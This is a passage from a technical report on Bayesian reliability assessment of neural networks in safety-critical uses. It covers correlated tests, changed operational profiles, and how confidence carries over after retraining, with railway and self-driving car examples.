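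A few failures can also help, provided the prior has a lower bound above zero. Seeing both successes and failures rules out λ = 1, so later successes can again raise confidence towards certainty, though this may take a very large number of tests.

A prior based on verified regions remains valid when the tests are correlated, because the proofs and the uncovered share do not depend on the order of the inputs. Correlation does make it harder for the assessor to strengthen that prior by testing. If the assessor estimated the uncovered share from successive camera frames, that estimate would also need correcting for correlation.

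For a network with fixed weights and no memory of earlier inputs, developers can remove much of the correlation by choosing test images at random from many separate journeys. This does not correct faulty labels or an unrepresentative set of journeys. Checking for those problems requires separate evidence, since more tests of the same kind would repeat them.

### Changed use

In 2017, Bishop and Povyakalo studied the case where the operational profile differs from the one used in testing. A simple limit follows from the definition of the failure probability. If no input is more than r times as common in the new profile as in the old one, then

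new pfd ≤ r × old pfd

In the first railway example, snow had the largest relative increase on the mountain line, from 0.01 of the profile to 0.20. So r is 20, and a bound of 10⁻³ from tests on the old line would become 0.02. If the new line had a kind of signal that never occurred on the old one, r would be infinite and the old tests would give no bound.

Verified regions carry over better. The proofs still hold after the change, and the assessor can replace the old ε, which no longer applies, by measuring coverage on unlabelled inputs from the new line. The new ε may be much larger.

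The assessor must also review θ. Doubt about whether any region contains two true labels stays the same, because it does not depend on how often inputs occur. An allowance such as "at most 0.03% of inputs fall in a region with the wrong label" was measured under the old profile, so someone has to measure it again.

Confidence that a network is fault-free carries over to a new use only if that use has the same range of demands and the same correct responses, as Strigini and Povyakalo require. A network that is fault-free on one country's signals could still fail on another's.

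### Retrained networks

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests to be run on the same software version that the reliability claim covers, so results from before retraining do not count directly toward a claim about the retrained network.

Developers might point to a steady improvement across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several trend models to 528 times a human driver took over from a Waymo car in 51 months of testing. The better models put the median distance to the next takeover at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. The researchers recommend these models for planning tests but not for safety claims, because the latest update could have made the car much worse and the trend would not show it until the next failure.

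Littlewood and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in 2020. According to Salako and Zhao's summary, it combines the old system's record with confidence that the new system is no worse, and it can also apply when a system moves to a new environment. Salako and Muhammad cite later extensions to self-driving cars.

A worked example shows how much confidence can carry over. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the old network's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the retrained network is no worse than the old one. The old network then passes 2,663 tests. One might expect about 89% confidence that the new network meets 10⁻³, by subtracting the 10% doubt about retraining from 99%. However, the following prior also fits both statements:

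| Belief | Old network's pfd | New network's pfd | Chance that the old network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | just above 10⁻³ | just above 10⁻³ | 0.070 |

Only the first row is favourable to the new network, so confidence in it is

0.8 × 0.766 / (0.8 × 0.766 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.070) ≈ 0.85

If the old network passed 20,000 tests, the result would fall to 0.52. The tests make it more likely that the old network was perfect, and the assessor has not ruled out that retraining ruined the network in that case. To prevent this drop, the assessor would need evidence that retraining is unlikely to do harm even if the old network was excellent.

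A verification-based prior no longer applies after the network is retrained, because its proofs apply only to the old weights. Developers can build a new prior by running the verifier again, checking that the retrained network labels the centres correctly, and measuring the new uncovered share. They can reuse the labelled examples and the evidence about distances between classes. If the new prior again supported 90% confidence in a failure probability bound of 10⁻⁴, the assessor could be at least 90% confident in a bound of 10⁻³ before testing the new network, compared with 85% from the old network's record.

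When a network is retrained after failing a test, assessors can either restart the count or keep the failure on record. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that retraining changed nothing. With the uniform prior and the goal of surviving 46 demands, a failure on the first test would leave 9,228 more tests to run, while restarting would require only 4,602. The larger number is conservative only if retraining has not made the network worse, and rerunning the verifier can provide some evidence of that.
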